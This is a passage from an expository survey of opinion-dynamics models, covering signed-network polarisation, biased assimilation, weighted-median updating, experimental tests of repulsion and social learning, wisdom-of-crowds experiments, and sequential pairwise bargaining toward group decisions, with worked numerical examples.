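Altafini proves that in any connected network with two-way links, opinions settle into two camps at opposite values if the network is balanced, and all go to zero if it is not. In the balanced case, reversing the sign of every opinion in one camp turns a foe's pull towards the opposite opinion into a friend's ordinary pull, so the opinions follow the averaging rule and reach a consensus. Here the consensus is (0.8 + 0.2 − 0.4)/3 = 0.2, and undoing the reversal puts agent 3 at −0.2. (If this mean is zero, the camps coincide.) In the unbalanced triangle, opinions stop changing only when friends agree and foes hold exact opposites. Agent 1 would have to agree with agent 2, who agrees with agent 3, who holds the opposite of agent 1's opinion. Agent 1's opinion must therefore equal its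 own opposite, which makes all three opinions zero.

Balance is a demanding condition in a dense network. By Altafini's count, in a connected network of n agents and m links, only one in 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ⁺¹ of the possible patterns of friendship and hostility is balanced. If everyone knows everyone else, that is one in two for three agents and about one in 69 billion for ten. Real friendships and enmities do not form at random, so this does not estimate how often communities split. But a single link that breaks the balance is enough to replace lasting opposition with general indifference, where every opinion ends at zero. Three parties who are all hostile to one another also end at zero, which seems unrealistic as a model of politics.

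The rule also needs a scale with a meaningful zero, because every opinion must have an opposite, and a speed limit of 100 has no obvious opposite. Averaging, by contrast, works the same way wherever the scale starts. Although agent 3 left the group's starting range of 0.2 to 0.8, no agent ends further from zero than the most extreme initial opinion, so the model explains opposition between camps better than it explains growing extremism.

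An agent can respond to a foe by moving towards the opposite of the foe's opinion or by moving away from the opinion itself. *Dynamics over Signed Networks* (Shi, Altafini and Baras, 2017) compares the two rules. Under the second, the repelling rule, an agent moves towards each friend by a fraction α of the gap between their opinions and away from each foe by a fraction β of the gap. If friendly links alone connect the whole group and α is not too large, the group still reaches consensus at the mean of its initial opinions as long as hostility stays below a critical strength. Above that strength, opinions grow without limit from almost every starting point.

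In the triangle where only agents 1 and 3 are foes, their friendship with agent 2 shrinks the gap between them by a fraction α each round, while their hostility widens it by a fraction 2β because both back away. The gap is therefore multiplied by 1 − α + 2β each round, so the critical β is half of α. With α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, the gap shrinks by 5% a round and all three agents eventually agree. With both at 0.25, it grows by 25% a round, from 0.4 to about 3.7 after ten rounds.

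Such opinions fall outside the scale of any questionnaire, so a model with repulsion also needs a rule that stops them at the ends of the scale. Many modellers make repulsion depend on the distance between opinions instead of on fixed enmities. In *Co-evolution of groups and opinions in an agent-based model*, an agent moves a fixed fraction of the gap towards an opinion within its tolerance and the same fraction away from any other. With a tolerance of 0.5 and a fraction of 0.2, an agent at 0.3 would move to 0.38 after meeting someone at 0.7, but to 0.18 after meeting someone at 0.9. Under bounded confidence, it would stay at 0.3 in the second case.

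### Mixed evidence and a growing lean

People can also become more extreme without moving away from anybody. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed the same inconclusive evidence to people with opposing views, and both sides became more extreme. The usual explanation is biased assimilation, in which people accept evidence that suits them at face value and look for faults in the rest.

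Dandekar and colleagues build this into DeGroot's rule. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and an opinion of 0.7 counts as 0.7 units of support for one side and 0.3 for the other. Let s be the sum of the neighbours' opinions, each multiplied by the strength of its link, d the total strength of those links, and w the agent's weight on itself. The neighbours then supply support s for position 1 and d − s for position 0. The agent multiplies the first by xᵢᵇ and the second by (1 − xᵢ)ᵇ before it averages:

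xᵢ(k+1) = (wxᵢ + xᵢᵇs) / (w + xᵢᵇs + (1 − xᵢ)ᵇ(d − s)).

When the bias parameter b is zero, the agent is unbiased and the formula is DeGroot's. A larger b makes the agent discount opposing support more heavily. The rule is simpler for an agent with no self-weight if we write its opinion as odds, x/(1 − x). The new odds are the old odds raised to the power b, multiplied by the neighbours' odds, s/(d − s).

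Suppose an agent with b = 2 holds 0.7 and its sources average 0.5. The agent moves to 0.845, then to 0.967, and on towards 1, even though the sources' odds of 1 should pull it back towards the middle. An agent who starts at 0.3 and reads the same sources moves towards 0. If the sources average 0.4, the dividing line shifts to 0.6, so an agent at 0.55 moves towards 0 while one at 0.7 still moves towards 1. With b below 1, the agent settles at an intermediate opinion wherever it starts.

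In a network, the sources are themselves biased readers. Dandekar and colleagues analyse two communities of equal size, one starting at x₀ > 1/2 and the other at 1 − x₀. Everyone has the same bias, no self-weight, and h neighbours in their own community for each neighbour in the other, where h is greater than 1. The outcome depends on b and h:

- If b is at least 1, the communities go to 1 and 0.
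- If b lies between 2/(h + 1) and 1, they settle at two separate values on either side of 1/2.
- If b is below 2/(h + 1), both go to 1/2.

The lower threshold comes from what happens near the midpoint. If a community leans slightly to one side, its members' neighbours on average lean (h − 1)/(h + 1) times as much, because one in every h + 1 leans the other way. The agent's own bias adds b times its lean. The lean therefore grows if b + (h − 1)/(h + 1) exceeds 1, which is the same as b > 2/(h + 1). For communities that start at 0.6 and 0.4 with h = 3, solving for the resting points gives:

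| Bias b | Where the two communities end |
|---|---|
| 0 or 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
| 1 or more | 1 and 0 |

When b = 0, the lean shrinks however large h is, so in this model segregation alone never drives communities apart. But more segregation lowers the bias needed to do so. When h = 9, any b above 0.2 is enough.

The theorem's agreement at 0.5 depends on the two communities being exact mirror images. When both lean the same way, their common lean is multiplied by 1 + b each round, so any bias makes it grow. Starting from 0.61 and 0.4 with b = 0.4, both communities are above the midpoint after eight rounds, and from there they approach 1 together. Mild bias therefore produces an extreme consensus, which social psychologists call group polarization, far more readily than a moderate one.

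Dandekar and colleagues also ask whether recommendation algorithms push readers apart. In their model, readers own red and blue books. An algorithm follows random chains from a reader to one of their books, then to another owner of that book, then to another of that owner's books. If it recommends the book at the end of one chain, readers who own mostly one colour move further toward that colour only if they are biased in which recommendations they accept. If it runs many chains and recommends the most frequent end point, even unbiased readers move further, because a slight majority of red among the end points is enough to make the top recommendation red every time.

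Biased assimilation and directional updating can both lead to extremes without repulsion. *Opinion dynamics* notes that directional updating can polarise a group whose members mostly hear from like-minded people.

### Moving to the median

Mei, Bullo and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics*, object instead that averaging makes an opinion's pull grow with its distance, as French assumed, so the most distant opinion attracts most strongly. One person who adopts an extreme enough opinion can shift a whole connected group as far as they like.

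In the weighted-median model, one randomly chosen agent at a time moves to the weighted median of the opinions it sees, including its own. The weighted median is an opinion with at most half of the weight the agent assigns below it and at most half above it. If several opinions qualify, the agent takes the one closest to its own.

Suppose an agent at 0.4 gives a weight of 0.2 to each of five opinions: 0.3, 0.35, its own 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The average is 0.43 and the median is 0.4. If the neighbour at 0.6 becomes an extremist and moves to 1, the average rises to 0.51 but the median stays at 0.4. On a scale without an upper end, the extremist could move to 10, which would raise the average to 2.31. The median would still be 0.4, because the extremist counts as one opinion above 0.4 no matter how far above it is.

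An agent who minimises the weighted sum of squared opinion gaps will choose a weighted average, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. An agent who minimises the weighted sum of absolute gaps will choose a weighted median instead, because each opinion then pulls with a force equal to its weight, however distant it is. Mei and colleagues use absolute gaps as a neutral assumption, since no accepted psychological theory establishes whether people are more sensitive to distant opinions or to nearby ones.

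With median updates, a connected network no longer guarantees agreement. In the line network with its original weights, agents at 0, 0.4 and 1 never move. Agents 1 and 3 give exactly half their weight to themselves, so their own opinions qualify as medians. If each gave itself slightly less than half, both would jump to 0.4 the first time they were chosen.

The outcome of the median rule depends on whether the network contains cohesive sets, groups whose members each give at least half their weight to the set, themselves included. Once the members of a cohesive set share an opinion, outsiders cannot change it. For example, if two trios of friends are joined by a single link and everyone weights themselves and their neighbours equally, even the two people on the link give three quarters of their weight to their own trio. If one trio holds 0.2 and the other 0.8, DeGroot's rule brings all six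 people to 0.5, while the median rule leaves both trios at their starting opinions.

Mei and colleagues prove that opinions settle after finitely many updates with probability 1. They call a cohesive set maximal if no outsider gives it more than half their weight. Consensus is certain from every starting point if the only maximal cohesive set is the whole group. If there is a smaller one, as in the example of the two trios, some starting points rule consensus out. Weak links may also have no effect. An agent with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 on four opinions always moves to the median of the first three, whatever the fourth is. *Convergence, Consensus and Dissensus in the Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics* (Mei, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2022) shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given network is almost sure to end in lasting disagreement, so no known method does this quickly for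 all large networks.

In simulations by Mei and colleagues, extreme opinions survive mainly at the edges of the network, among people who have few listeners and mostly see other extremists. Larger and more tightly clustered groups are also less likely to agree. But the median rule can only preserve extreme opinions, not create them, because a median is always an opinion that somebody already holds.

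In one direct comparison, the median rule predicted people's answers better than averaging did. Groups of six anonymous people in an online experiment estimated the number of dots in a picture or the share of a colour over three rounds, seeing all six answers between rounds. Mei and colleagues predicted each person's third answer from the group's second answers. For 71 people who estimated dots, the median prediction error was about 7% with the median rule and about 13% with averaging. For 55 people who estimated colours, the median rule halved the error. These tasks suit the median because they have correct answers, so a wild guess is probably a mistake and people have good reason to ignore it. That reason doesn't apply in the same way to a distant view on immigration.

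### Whether people move away from opposing views

Repulsion is a claim about individuals, so experimenters can test it by showing someone an opposing opinion and measuring whether their own opinion moves toward it or away from it. Many older experiments did not isolate the effect. Some showed participants a distant opinion from an outside group together with a more extreme version of their own group's opinion, so a participant who became more extreme might have been moving toward their own group's opinion rather than away from the outside group's.

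Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, designed two experiments to avoid this. In the first, 89 sociology students in Groningen rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. They then saw one other person's opinion on one issue, said how much they expected to like that person, and gave their own opinion again. Each student did this seven to nine times with new people and issues, which gave 617 observations in total.

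On average, participants moved further towards the other person's opinion the more they had disagreed. At a distance of 60 points, the fitted curve implies a move of about 13 points towards the other opinion. The curve does not bend down at large distances, as it would if people ignored or moved away from distant opinions. Participants moved away mainly when they already nearly agreed with the other person, which left little room to move closer.

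The second experiment tested whether dislike made a difference. A hundred students interacted in live, anonymous pairs. In about half of the 850 interactions, participants could learn something off-putting about their partner: that the partner studied another subject, had betrayed them in a Prisoner's Dilemma (a game in which each player gains by betraying the other), or had chosen to send them an insulting message. They then saw the partner's opinion.

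| Move after seeing the partner's opinion | Control | Dislike condition |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the partner | 34.7% | 33.0% |
| None | 57.9% | 58.3% |
| Away from the partner | 7.4% | 8.7% |

The small difference in moves away could easily be due to chance. The weak point is the manipulation, which lowered the average liking score only from 60 to 57 out of 100. Just 26% of scores in the dislike condition were below the midpoint, compared with 16% in the control condition, so few participants can have felt real hostility towards their partner. Takács and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the participants were fellow students who met only through a screen and had no group to defend. Their data therefore count strongly against the idea that opinion distance alone repels people, but much less strongly against repulsion between enemies.

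The same data fit poorly with bounded confidence. In the second experiment, about half of the participants did not move, but this share was the same at medium and large distances, whereas a confidence radius should have made it rise with distance. It is less clear whether the data also count against the median rule. Under that rule, a person who sees only their own opinion and one other either stays put or adopts the other opinion completely. A mixture of people who do one or the other would also produce an average move that grows with distance.

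*Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* reports the same tendency in networks. In 16 groups, majority and minority members mostly moved towards each other over three rounds, and the minority moved further.

The strongest contrary result comes from a field experiment on Twitter, which found that partisans became more extreme when taken out of their echo chambers. *Attraction by pairwise coherence explains the emergence of ideological sorting* cites this experiment as its reason for modelling repulsion. Unlike the Groningen students, the partisans were dealing with political opponents. But the result does not show that they were distancing themselves from those opponents, because reading opposing arguments with enough bias would also have made them more extreme. Observational studies of online networks also tend to favour limited confidence or divergence,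 according to *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, but they have trouble separating influence from people's choice of whom to follow.

More recent human evidence is thin. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), Americans discussed the defence budget with a chatbot. A sizeable subgroup of conservatives kept or raised their preferred budget after a chatbot argued for cuts. Keeping one's opinion is stubbornness, however, not repulsion, and one of the participants counted as showing a backfire effect had talked to a neutral chatbot, which had no opposing position to recoil from. (Language-model agents seem to differ from people here: in *A Large Language Model-Driven Agent-Based Modeling Framework with Multi-Round Communication* (2026), 30 to 39% of their updates were repulsive.)

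Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024) come closest to bridging laboratory and field research in *Polarization on social media*. They recruited people on Facebook and measured their opinions before and after showing them arguments from different ideological positions. Participants moved towards the arguments, though less so when the source seemed ideologically remote. The evidence for repulsion was weak and appeared only at very large disagreement. In a simulated social network using the estimated responses, showing users more opposing views reduced polarisation. A modeller who had assumed strong repulsion could have concluded the opposite and advised platforms to show users fewer opposing views.

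## What people do in network experiments

The Groningen students each responded once to another person's opinion. The update rules also predict what happens when people respond over repeated rounds to neighbours who are revising their opinions too. To test these predictions, researchers put people in a network, control what each of them sees and record every revision.

### Averaging or reasoning

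Someone who averages uses the neighbours' latest opinions without asking what they are based on, while a Bayesian infers the information behind those opinions and counts each piece once. The two methods often give the same answer, so in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) chose networks in which the answers would differ.

Seven participants sat apart and played anonymously. One bag held five yellow balls and two blue ones, and another held the reverse. The experimenters picked a bag at random and gave each participant a private clue that had a 5/7 probability of matching the bag's main colour. Everyone guessed the colour, then saw their neighbours' guesses and guessed again, for six rounds on average. Participants had a map of the network and kept a record of all the guesses they had seen, so they did not have to rely on memory. They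 earned money if their guess in a randomly chosen round was right.

With only two possible guesses, averaging becomes a majority rule. Each person adopts the colour that most people in their neighbourhood, including themselves, guessed last time, and keeps their current guess if there is a tie. Suppose seven people form a chain of three triangles. A, B and C see one another, as do C, D and E, and E, F and G. The bag is mostly yellow, but A, B and C have blue clues and the other four have yellow ones.

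If all seven follow the majority rule, A, B and C never change. A and B see only blue guesses, and C sees three blue and two yellow. If all seven are Bayesians and know it, they escape:

1. In round 2, E guesses yellow. C infers that F and G cannot both have blue clues, but the odds are still 4 to 3 in favour of blue, so C guesses blue again in round 3.
2. C also guessed blue in round 2, which tells E that A, B and C all have blue clues. E can see everyone else's first guess and now knows all seven clues.
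3. E still guesses yellow in round 3, so C realises that most of the clues are yellow and switches in round 4. A and B know that C sees everything they see and more, so they copy C in round 5.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a group like A, B and C a clan, meaning that each member has at least as many links inside the group as outside it. They ran the game with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, in 2011 and with 350 students at ITAM, a leading university in Mexico City, in 2017. The table covers situations in which Bayesians would never behave as described. For the first two rows, this assumes that everyone is Bayesian and knows it.

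| Behaviour | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan stays on the wrong colour although Bayesians would have changed | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| A person fails to copy a neighbour who sees everything they see and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| A person responds to a neighbour who has nothing new to tell them | 93.1% | 61.4% |
| A person could have worked out the majority of the clues but switches as the majority rule prescribes | 94.5% | 60.0% |

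Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesians and the rest averagers, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points. The difference is about 1.8 times its standard error, so it could be partly chance. The difference in how often clans stayed wrong is much clearer, although the student figure is based on only 33 cases.

Both rules give the same guess in round 2, and participants in both samples departed from it about 13% of the time, so carelessness does not explain the difference. Education might explain it, but the samples also differed in country, year and setting.

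It is also doubtful that many students reasoned exactly like C. The Bayesians in the model assume that nobody makes mistakes, but by round 4 more than half of the sessions contained guesses that this assumption rules out. Chandrasekhar and colleagues calculate that if a computer could solve the simplest error-free version in one second, allowing for mistakes would take it about 377 million years. Some students may have trusted well-connected neighbours, which would often look like Bayesian reasoning. *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) shows that even copying is optimal less often than the original paper stated, though the correction affects only one position in one of the three networks and none of the empirical results.

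The experiment can't distinguish averaging from the median rule either, because the villagers' results support both equally. When there are only two options and all weights are equal, the median of a neighbourhood is its majority, and a clan is a cohesive set in the sense used by Mei and colleagues.

Limiting people to two options also makes errors more persistent. If people could report any number between 0 and 1, small changes would pass through C to A and B, and a large group of averagers, each with a limited number of neighbours, would approach the truth. With two options, a clan that agrees on the wrong answer ignores any amount of outside evidence. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated the majority rule on the real networks of 75 Indian villages, with first clues that were right 60% of the time. On average, 20 to 25% of people got stuck on the wrong answer.

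Other experiments mostly point towards naive learning, though not in the smallest networks. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite a study in which groups of three behaved consistently with Bayesian reasoning, and another in which groups of four exchanged numerical estimates and counted the same information twice. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) reports that seeing more people's guesses improves accuracy when those guesses do not share a social source. In *Learning in Canonical Networks*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2022) studied much larger networks and found two patterns that averaging would produce. A network with a few highly connected celebrities was more likely to settle on a wrong consensus, and one made up of separate communities was more likely to keep diverse opinions.

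### Talking it over

In the experiments above, participants could exchange only guesses. Friedkin and Johnsen instead let groups of two, three or four people discuss an issue, and used the results to evaluate their model in *Assessing the Model* (2011). Participants wrote down their opinions before and after the discussion. They also divided a fixed number of chips among the group's members, including themselves, to show how much each person had influenced their final opinion. Each participant's division gives one row of the weight matrix. It also gives that participant's susceptibility, assuming that susceptibility equals 1 minus self-weight.

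For example, suppose Ann starts at 40 and Ben at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. Ann keeps 70 of her 100 chips and gives Ben 30, so her susceptibility is 0.3. Ben keeps 40 and gives Ann 60, so his is 0.6. From only the starting opinions and chip allocations, the Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts final opinions of 42.5 for Ann and 62.3 for Ben, which the researcher can compare with the final opinions Ann and Ben wrote down.

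However, the chips are not fully independent evidence, because people allocate them after the discussion, when they already know who moved. If Ben notices that he has moved a long way towards Ann's opinion, he may give her more chips for that reason, and the model will then fit better than it would with weights measured beforehand.

Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016), in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, used this kind of experiment to follow 30 groups of four people as each group discussed a sequence of 15 issues. The model's predictions were close to the final opinions people recorded. The weights also changed from one issue to the next. The proposed mechanism is reflected appraisal, in which people judge their own standing by how much influence they had on earlier issues. Someone who swayed the group on one issue puts more weight on their own opinion on the next, so influence can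 become concentrated in one person even if the group starts out equal.

Such concentration matters most when an issue has a right answer. Noah Friedkin and Francesco Bullo (2017), in *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences*, study problems that one group member may know how to solve and can explain to the rest. Earlier experiments had given mixed results on whether the solver prevails. They provide evidence that the model in which people stay attached to their first opinions substantially clarifies when the solver does.

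We can see why with a group of four in which the solver holds the correct value, 100, and never moves, while the others start at 40 and weight all four members equally. What matters is the others' susceptibility:

| Susceptibility of the other three | Where they settle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 52 |

The same calculation applies to a stubborn member who is wrong. According to UC Santa Barbara's account of the research, groups adopt false positions at a substantial rate even when someone could explain how to find the true one. Still, averaging seems less natural for questions with a provable answer than for matters of taste, because a person who understands a proof that the answer is 100 has no reason to stop at 70.

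In later small-group experiments, Friedkin and co-authors asked people to appraise images of nine animals and two countries, Russia and North Korea. The theory sets limits on where a group's attitudes can settle, and participants' attitudes rarely fell outside them. Checking these limits is a weaker test than predicting each person's final attitude, because other theories may imply some of the same limits.

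### Whether influence makes a group more accurate

Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut, Frank Schweitzer and Dirk Helbing (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about geography and crime statistics, each five times in a row. Some students saw none of the others' answers, some saw the average and some saw every answer. Among those who received information, the answers became more alike, but the collective estimate did not become more accurate. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) points out that the set-up matches models of repeated averaging, since people saw their peers' earlier estimates and could revise their own.

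In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned 1,360 people to decentralised networks, centralised networks or a control condition without influence. Everyone in a decentralised network of 40 people had the same number of neighbours, while a centralised network had one person linked to everyone else. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, then revised their estimates twice, each time after seeing their neighbours' average. Influence made the group's average more accurate in decentralised networks and tended to make it less accurate in centralised ones.

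Centralisation cannot explain why the two experiments disagree, because the Zurich students had no central person. Everyone in a group received the same kind of information about everyone else. A more promising explanation is who revises most. If person i moves a fraction aᵢ of the way from their estimate xᵢ to the group's mean m, the mean changes by

average of aᵢ(m − xᵢ) = −Cov(a, x),

where Cov(a, x) is the covariance between how much people move and how high their first estimates are. If everyone moves by the same fraction, the covariance is zero. People then become more alike while the mean stays where it was, much as in Zurich. If people with bad estimates move more, the mean improves. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people see the group's mean:

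| | First estimates | Mean | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before influence | 100, 110, 150 | 120 | 20 |
| Everyone moves 40% of the way | 108, 114, 138 | 120 | 20 |
| They move 20%, 40% and 60% | 104, 114, 132 | 116.7 | 16.7 |

Becker and colleagues found that accurate participants did revise less. In a centralised network, this advantage is easily lost because the group's mean moves towards the central person's estimate, whether or not that improves the mean. With the same three people, the group would do well if it followed the person at 100 and badly if it followed the person at 150.

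But people do not always know when they are right. Granovskiy and colleagues (2015), in *Integration of Social Information by Human Groups*, found no significant link between lack of competence and willingness to change a guess. In their model, people first decide whether to take notice of the others, and those who do move towards the group's average in proportion to their distance from it. This can improve a group by removing outlying wrong answers, but only in some situations.

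Almaatouq and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four datasets with 4,002 participants and found that the effect of centralisation also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. For example, suppose the right answer is 100, nine people say 100 and one says 1,100. The mean is 200, and if all ten average equally, everyone will end up there. If they all adopt the answer of one randomly chosen person instead, they will be right nine times out of ten. Centralisation is harmful when the mean is better than most individual estimates, but it can help when a few wild guesses distort the mean.

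Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. It may be the most important property of the network, but to predict whether discussion will help a particular group, we also need to know the members' first estimates and have some idea of who will revise them.

### Why data rarely single out one rule

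Suppose two friends start at 0.2 and 0.8, and a researcher later finds them at 0.4 and 0.6. At least three rules fit perfectly. Under DeGroot's rule, each friend has given the other a weight of one third for one round. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, they have settled for good, with susceptibilities of 0.5 and no weight on their own current opinions. Under bounded confidence, each moves a third of the way towards anyone within a radius of 0.7. Further observations would separate them:

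| Rule | If they talk again | If each is later left alone | If they had started at 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | 0.467 and 0.533 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.333 and 0.667 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.333 and 0.667 |
| Bounded confidence | 0.467 and 0.533 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 and 1 |

No single column separates all three rules, so an experiment needs both repeated rounds and a range of starting distances. Sophisticated reasoning is also hard to identify from outcomes alone. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) notes that averaging and rational learning lead to qualitatively similar long-run results when the same people keep exchanging opinions. Chandrasekhar and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the sequence of guesses in networks chosen to distinguish the two.

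Measurement error can look like influence. Suppose a fifth of the variation in people's answers is random noise. Someone who first answers 20 points above the group's mean will, on average, answer only about 16 points above it the next time, even if they spoke to nobody in between. A researcher who fits an averaging rule to these answers would conclude that the person gave the others a weight of 0.2. Researchers can measure how much of the movement is noise by using a control group that answers twice without contact, like those in Zurich and in Becker and colleagues' experiment.

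Coarse scales can also hide small changes in opinion. A move from 5.1 to 5.4 doesn't show up on the European Social Survey's 11-point scale, so a person who gives other people's opinions a small weight can look like one who ignores them. *Opinion dynamics* notes that conformity pressure or a taboo can make public opinions milder than private ones. If the people around someone grow more tolerant of a view, that person may then seem to change their mind when they have only started to voice what they already thought.

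Outside the laboratory, influence is hard to measure mainly because similar people choose each other. *On the Impact of Social Cost in Opinion Dynamics* applies the Friedkin-Johnsen model to online data on which articles people endorse. If someone endorses an article after a friend has done so, the study counts this as influence. But two friends who both care about football may well endorse the same match report without either affecting the other, and one of them will still do it second. A larger dataset makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate still mixes influence with similarity. Random assignment to a network removes this ambiguity because participants do not choose their neighbours.

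Mohr, Hjorth and Porter (2026) write that researchers cannot feasibly measure the small-scale forces between people in large groups, and typically ask instead which individual rules would produce the large-scale pattern. Flache and colleagues distinguish calibration, which checks the assumptions about individuals against data, from validation, which checks the predicted outcome for the group. A model can pass validation with the wrong individual rule, as in the example of the two friends.

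Flache and colleagues concluded in 2017 that such models could not yet reliably predict opinion change in concrete situations. Far more behavioural data has become available since then, but in 2025 *Opinion dynamics* still listed connecting models more closely to data as one of the field's emerging frontiers. A rule that works in one setting may also fail in another. Flache and colleagues cite evidence that people voice their opinions more openly through a computer but influence each other more strongly face to face, so weights estimated from face-to-face discussions may be too high for an online network.

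## Bargaining in random pairs as a way to a group decision

Bargaining lets a group decide without anyone changing their mind, but a single pair may choose badly for everyone else, as Ann and Ben did when they set the thermostat without Cleo. In *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice*, Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017) propose that many random pairs bargain one after another, each starting from the previous pair's result.

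Their example is a university administrator with millions of dollars to spend on the campus. Students might ask for a new gym, a new library or a new student centre, and she could put those three to a vote. But the best plan may be a mixture nobody has named, such as new gym equipment, better dining and money for scholarships. She can't list every mixture on a ballot, but two students with different priorities may well come up with a good one by talking.

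Bargaining among all the students at once would probably leave the outcome unchanged. Suppose the alternatives lie on a line, with at least one student at each end. Any change from the current outcome makes somebody worse off, and that person refuses. If the current outcome is a random student's favourite, the negotiation amounts to letting that student decide.

### One pair after another

Sequential deliberation works as follows:

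1. The organiser takes some agent's bliss point as the first disagreement outcome.
2. She draws two agents at random, who try to agree on an outcome. If they fail, the disagreement outcome stands.
3. The result becomes the disagreement outcome for the next random pair.
4. After a set number of rounds, the latest result is the group's decision.

She may draw the same agent twice in one round, and that agent then simply picks its own bliss point.

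Fain and colleagues assume that each pair reaches the Nash bargaining solution, and that an agent's loss is the distance from its bliss point to the outcome. Suppose the group must choose a number from 0 to 10 and the disagreement outcome is 4. If a pair has bliss points at 0 and 10, any lower number is worse for the agent at 10 and any higher number is worse for the agent at 0, so they keep 4.

Agents at 6 and 9 both want a higher number. Up to 6, both gain equally as the number rises. Above 6, an outcome o gives the agent at 6 a gain of 8 − o and the agent at 9 a gain of o − 4. The product of their gains is 4 at 6, 3 at 7 and 0 at 8, so they move the decision to 6. The agent at 6 gets what it wants because it has less to lose if they fail to agree, just as Ben's heater strengthened his position.

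In both cases the result is the median of three numbers: the two bliss points and the disagreement outcome. Here is a longer run, in a group with bliss points at 0, 4, 6, 9 and 10:

| Round | Disagreement outcome | Bliss points of the pair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 and 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 and 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 and 10 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 and 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 and 6 | 6 |

The decision never settles, because the organiser will eventually draw two agents who both want to move it the same way. But the probability of each outcome converges. In the long run, the decision is at 6 about 38% of the time, at 4 and 9 about 25% each, and at 0 and 10 about 6% each. The best outcome is 6, with a social cost of 15. The expected social cost of the process is 17.4, so its distortion is 1.16.

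Bargaining changes only the shared decision, and each agent's preference stays the same from round to round. The weighted-median model also uses medians, but its agents move their own opinions to them.

### Median graphs

The same result holds in many spaces more complicated than a line. Each alternative is a point, and a link joins any two that are one step apart. The distance between two alternatives is the number of steps on a shortest path between them. In a median graph, any three alternatives have exactly one median, a point that lies on a shortest path between each pair of them. Lines, trees and rectangular grids are all median graphs. A triangle is not, because the shortest path between two corners is the link that joins them, and no point lies on all three links.

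On a grid, we can find the median one coordinate at a time. If two agents have bliss points at (1, 5) and (4, 2) and the disagreement outcome is (3, 7), the median is (3, 5). The first agent is 4 steps from the disagreement outcome and 2 from the median. The second is 6 steps from the disagreement outcome and 4 from the median, so the median is 2 steps better for both.

Equal gains at the median are the key to proving that it is the Nash solution. Let the median M be α steps from the first agent's bliss point, β steps from the second's and γ steps from the disagreement outcome. Since M lies on the shortest paths, the disagreement outcome is α + γ from the first agent and β + γ from the second, so moving to M gives each of them a gain of γ. Now consider another alternative, x steps from the first agent and y from the second. The gains from moving there add up to

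(α + γ − x) + (β + γ − y) = 2γ + (α + β) − (x + y).

The sum x + y is at least α + β, the distance between the two bliss points. The gains therefore add up to at most 2γ, and their product is at most γ², which M achieves.

Other alternatives may tie with M. Suppose the current campus plan has a pool but no gym, and one student wants both while the other wants neither. Swapping the pool for a gym would leave each student as well off as before. Fain and colleagues assume that pairs break such ties by choosing the alternative closest to the disagreement outcome, which again selects M.

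### The distortion bound

The alternatives in any median graph can be described by their answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, so that the distance between two alternatives is the number of questions on which they differ. For the numbers from 0 to 10, the questions could be "Is it at least 1?", "Is it at least 2?" and so on, which makes the number 4 four yeses followed by six noes. The set of all possible lists of answers is called a hypercube, and the median of three alternatives on it is the majority answer to each question. Two bargainers who agree on a question therefore get the answer they both want, and if they disagree, the existing answer stays.

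This lets Fain and colleagues analyse one question at a time. Suppose that a fraction f of the agents want a yes. In each round there are three possibilities:

- Both agents want a yes, with probability f², and the answer becomes yes.
- Both want a no, with probability (1 − f)², and the answer becomes no.
- They disagree, with probability 2f(1 − f), and nothing changes.

Let P be the long-run probability of a yes. Another round must leave it unchanged, so P = f² + 2f(1 − f)P, and therefore

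P = f²/(f² + (1 − f)²).

A yes puts a share 1 − f of the agents on the losing side, and a no puts a share f there. The expected share of losers is

P(1 − f) + (1 − P)f = f(1 − f)/(f² + (1 − f)²).

If those who want a yes are the minority, the best answer is no, and the share of losers is f. Dividing the expected share by f gives the distortion on this question:

(1 − f)/(f² + (1 − f)²).

| Share who want a yes | Long-run probability of a yes | Distortion |
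|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 1.098 |
| 0.2 | 0.059 | 1.176 |
| 0.293 | 0.146 | 1.207 |
| 0.4 | 0.308 | 1.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

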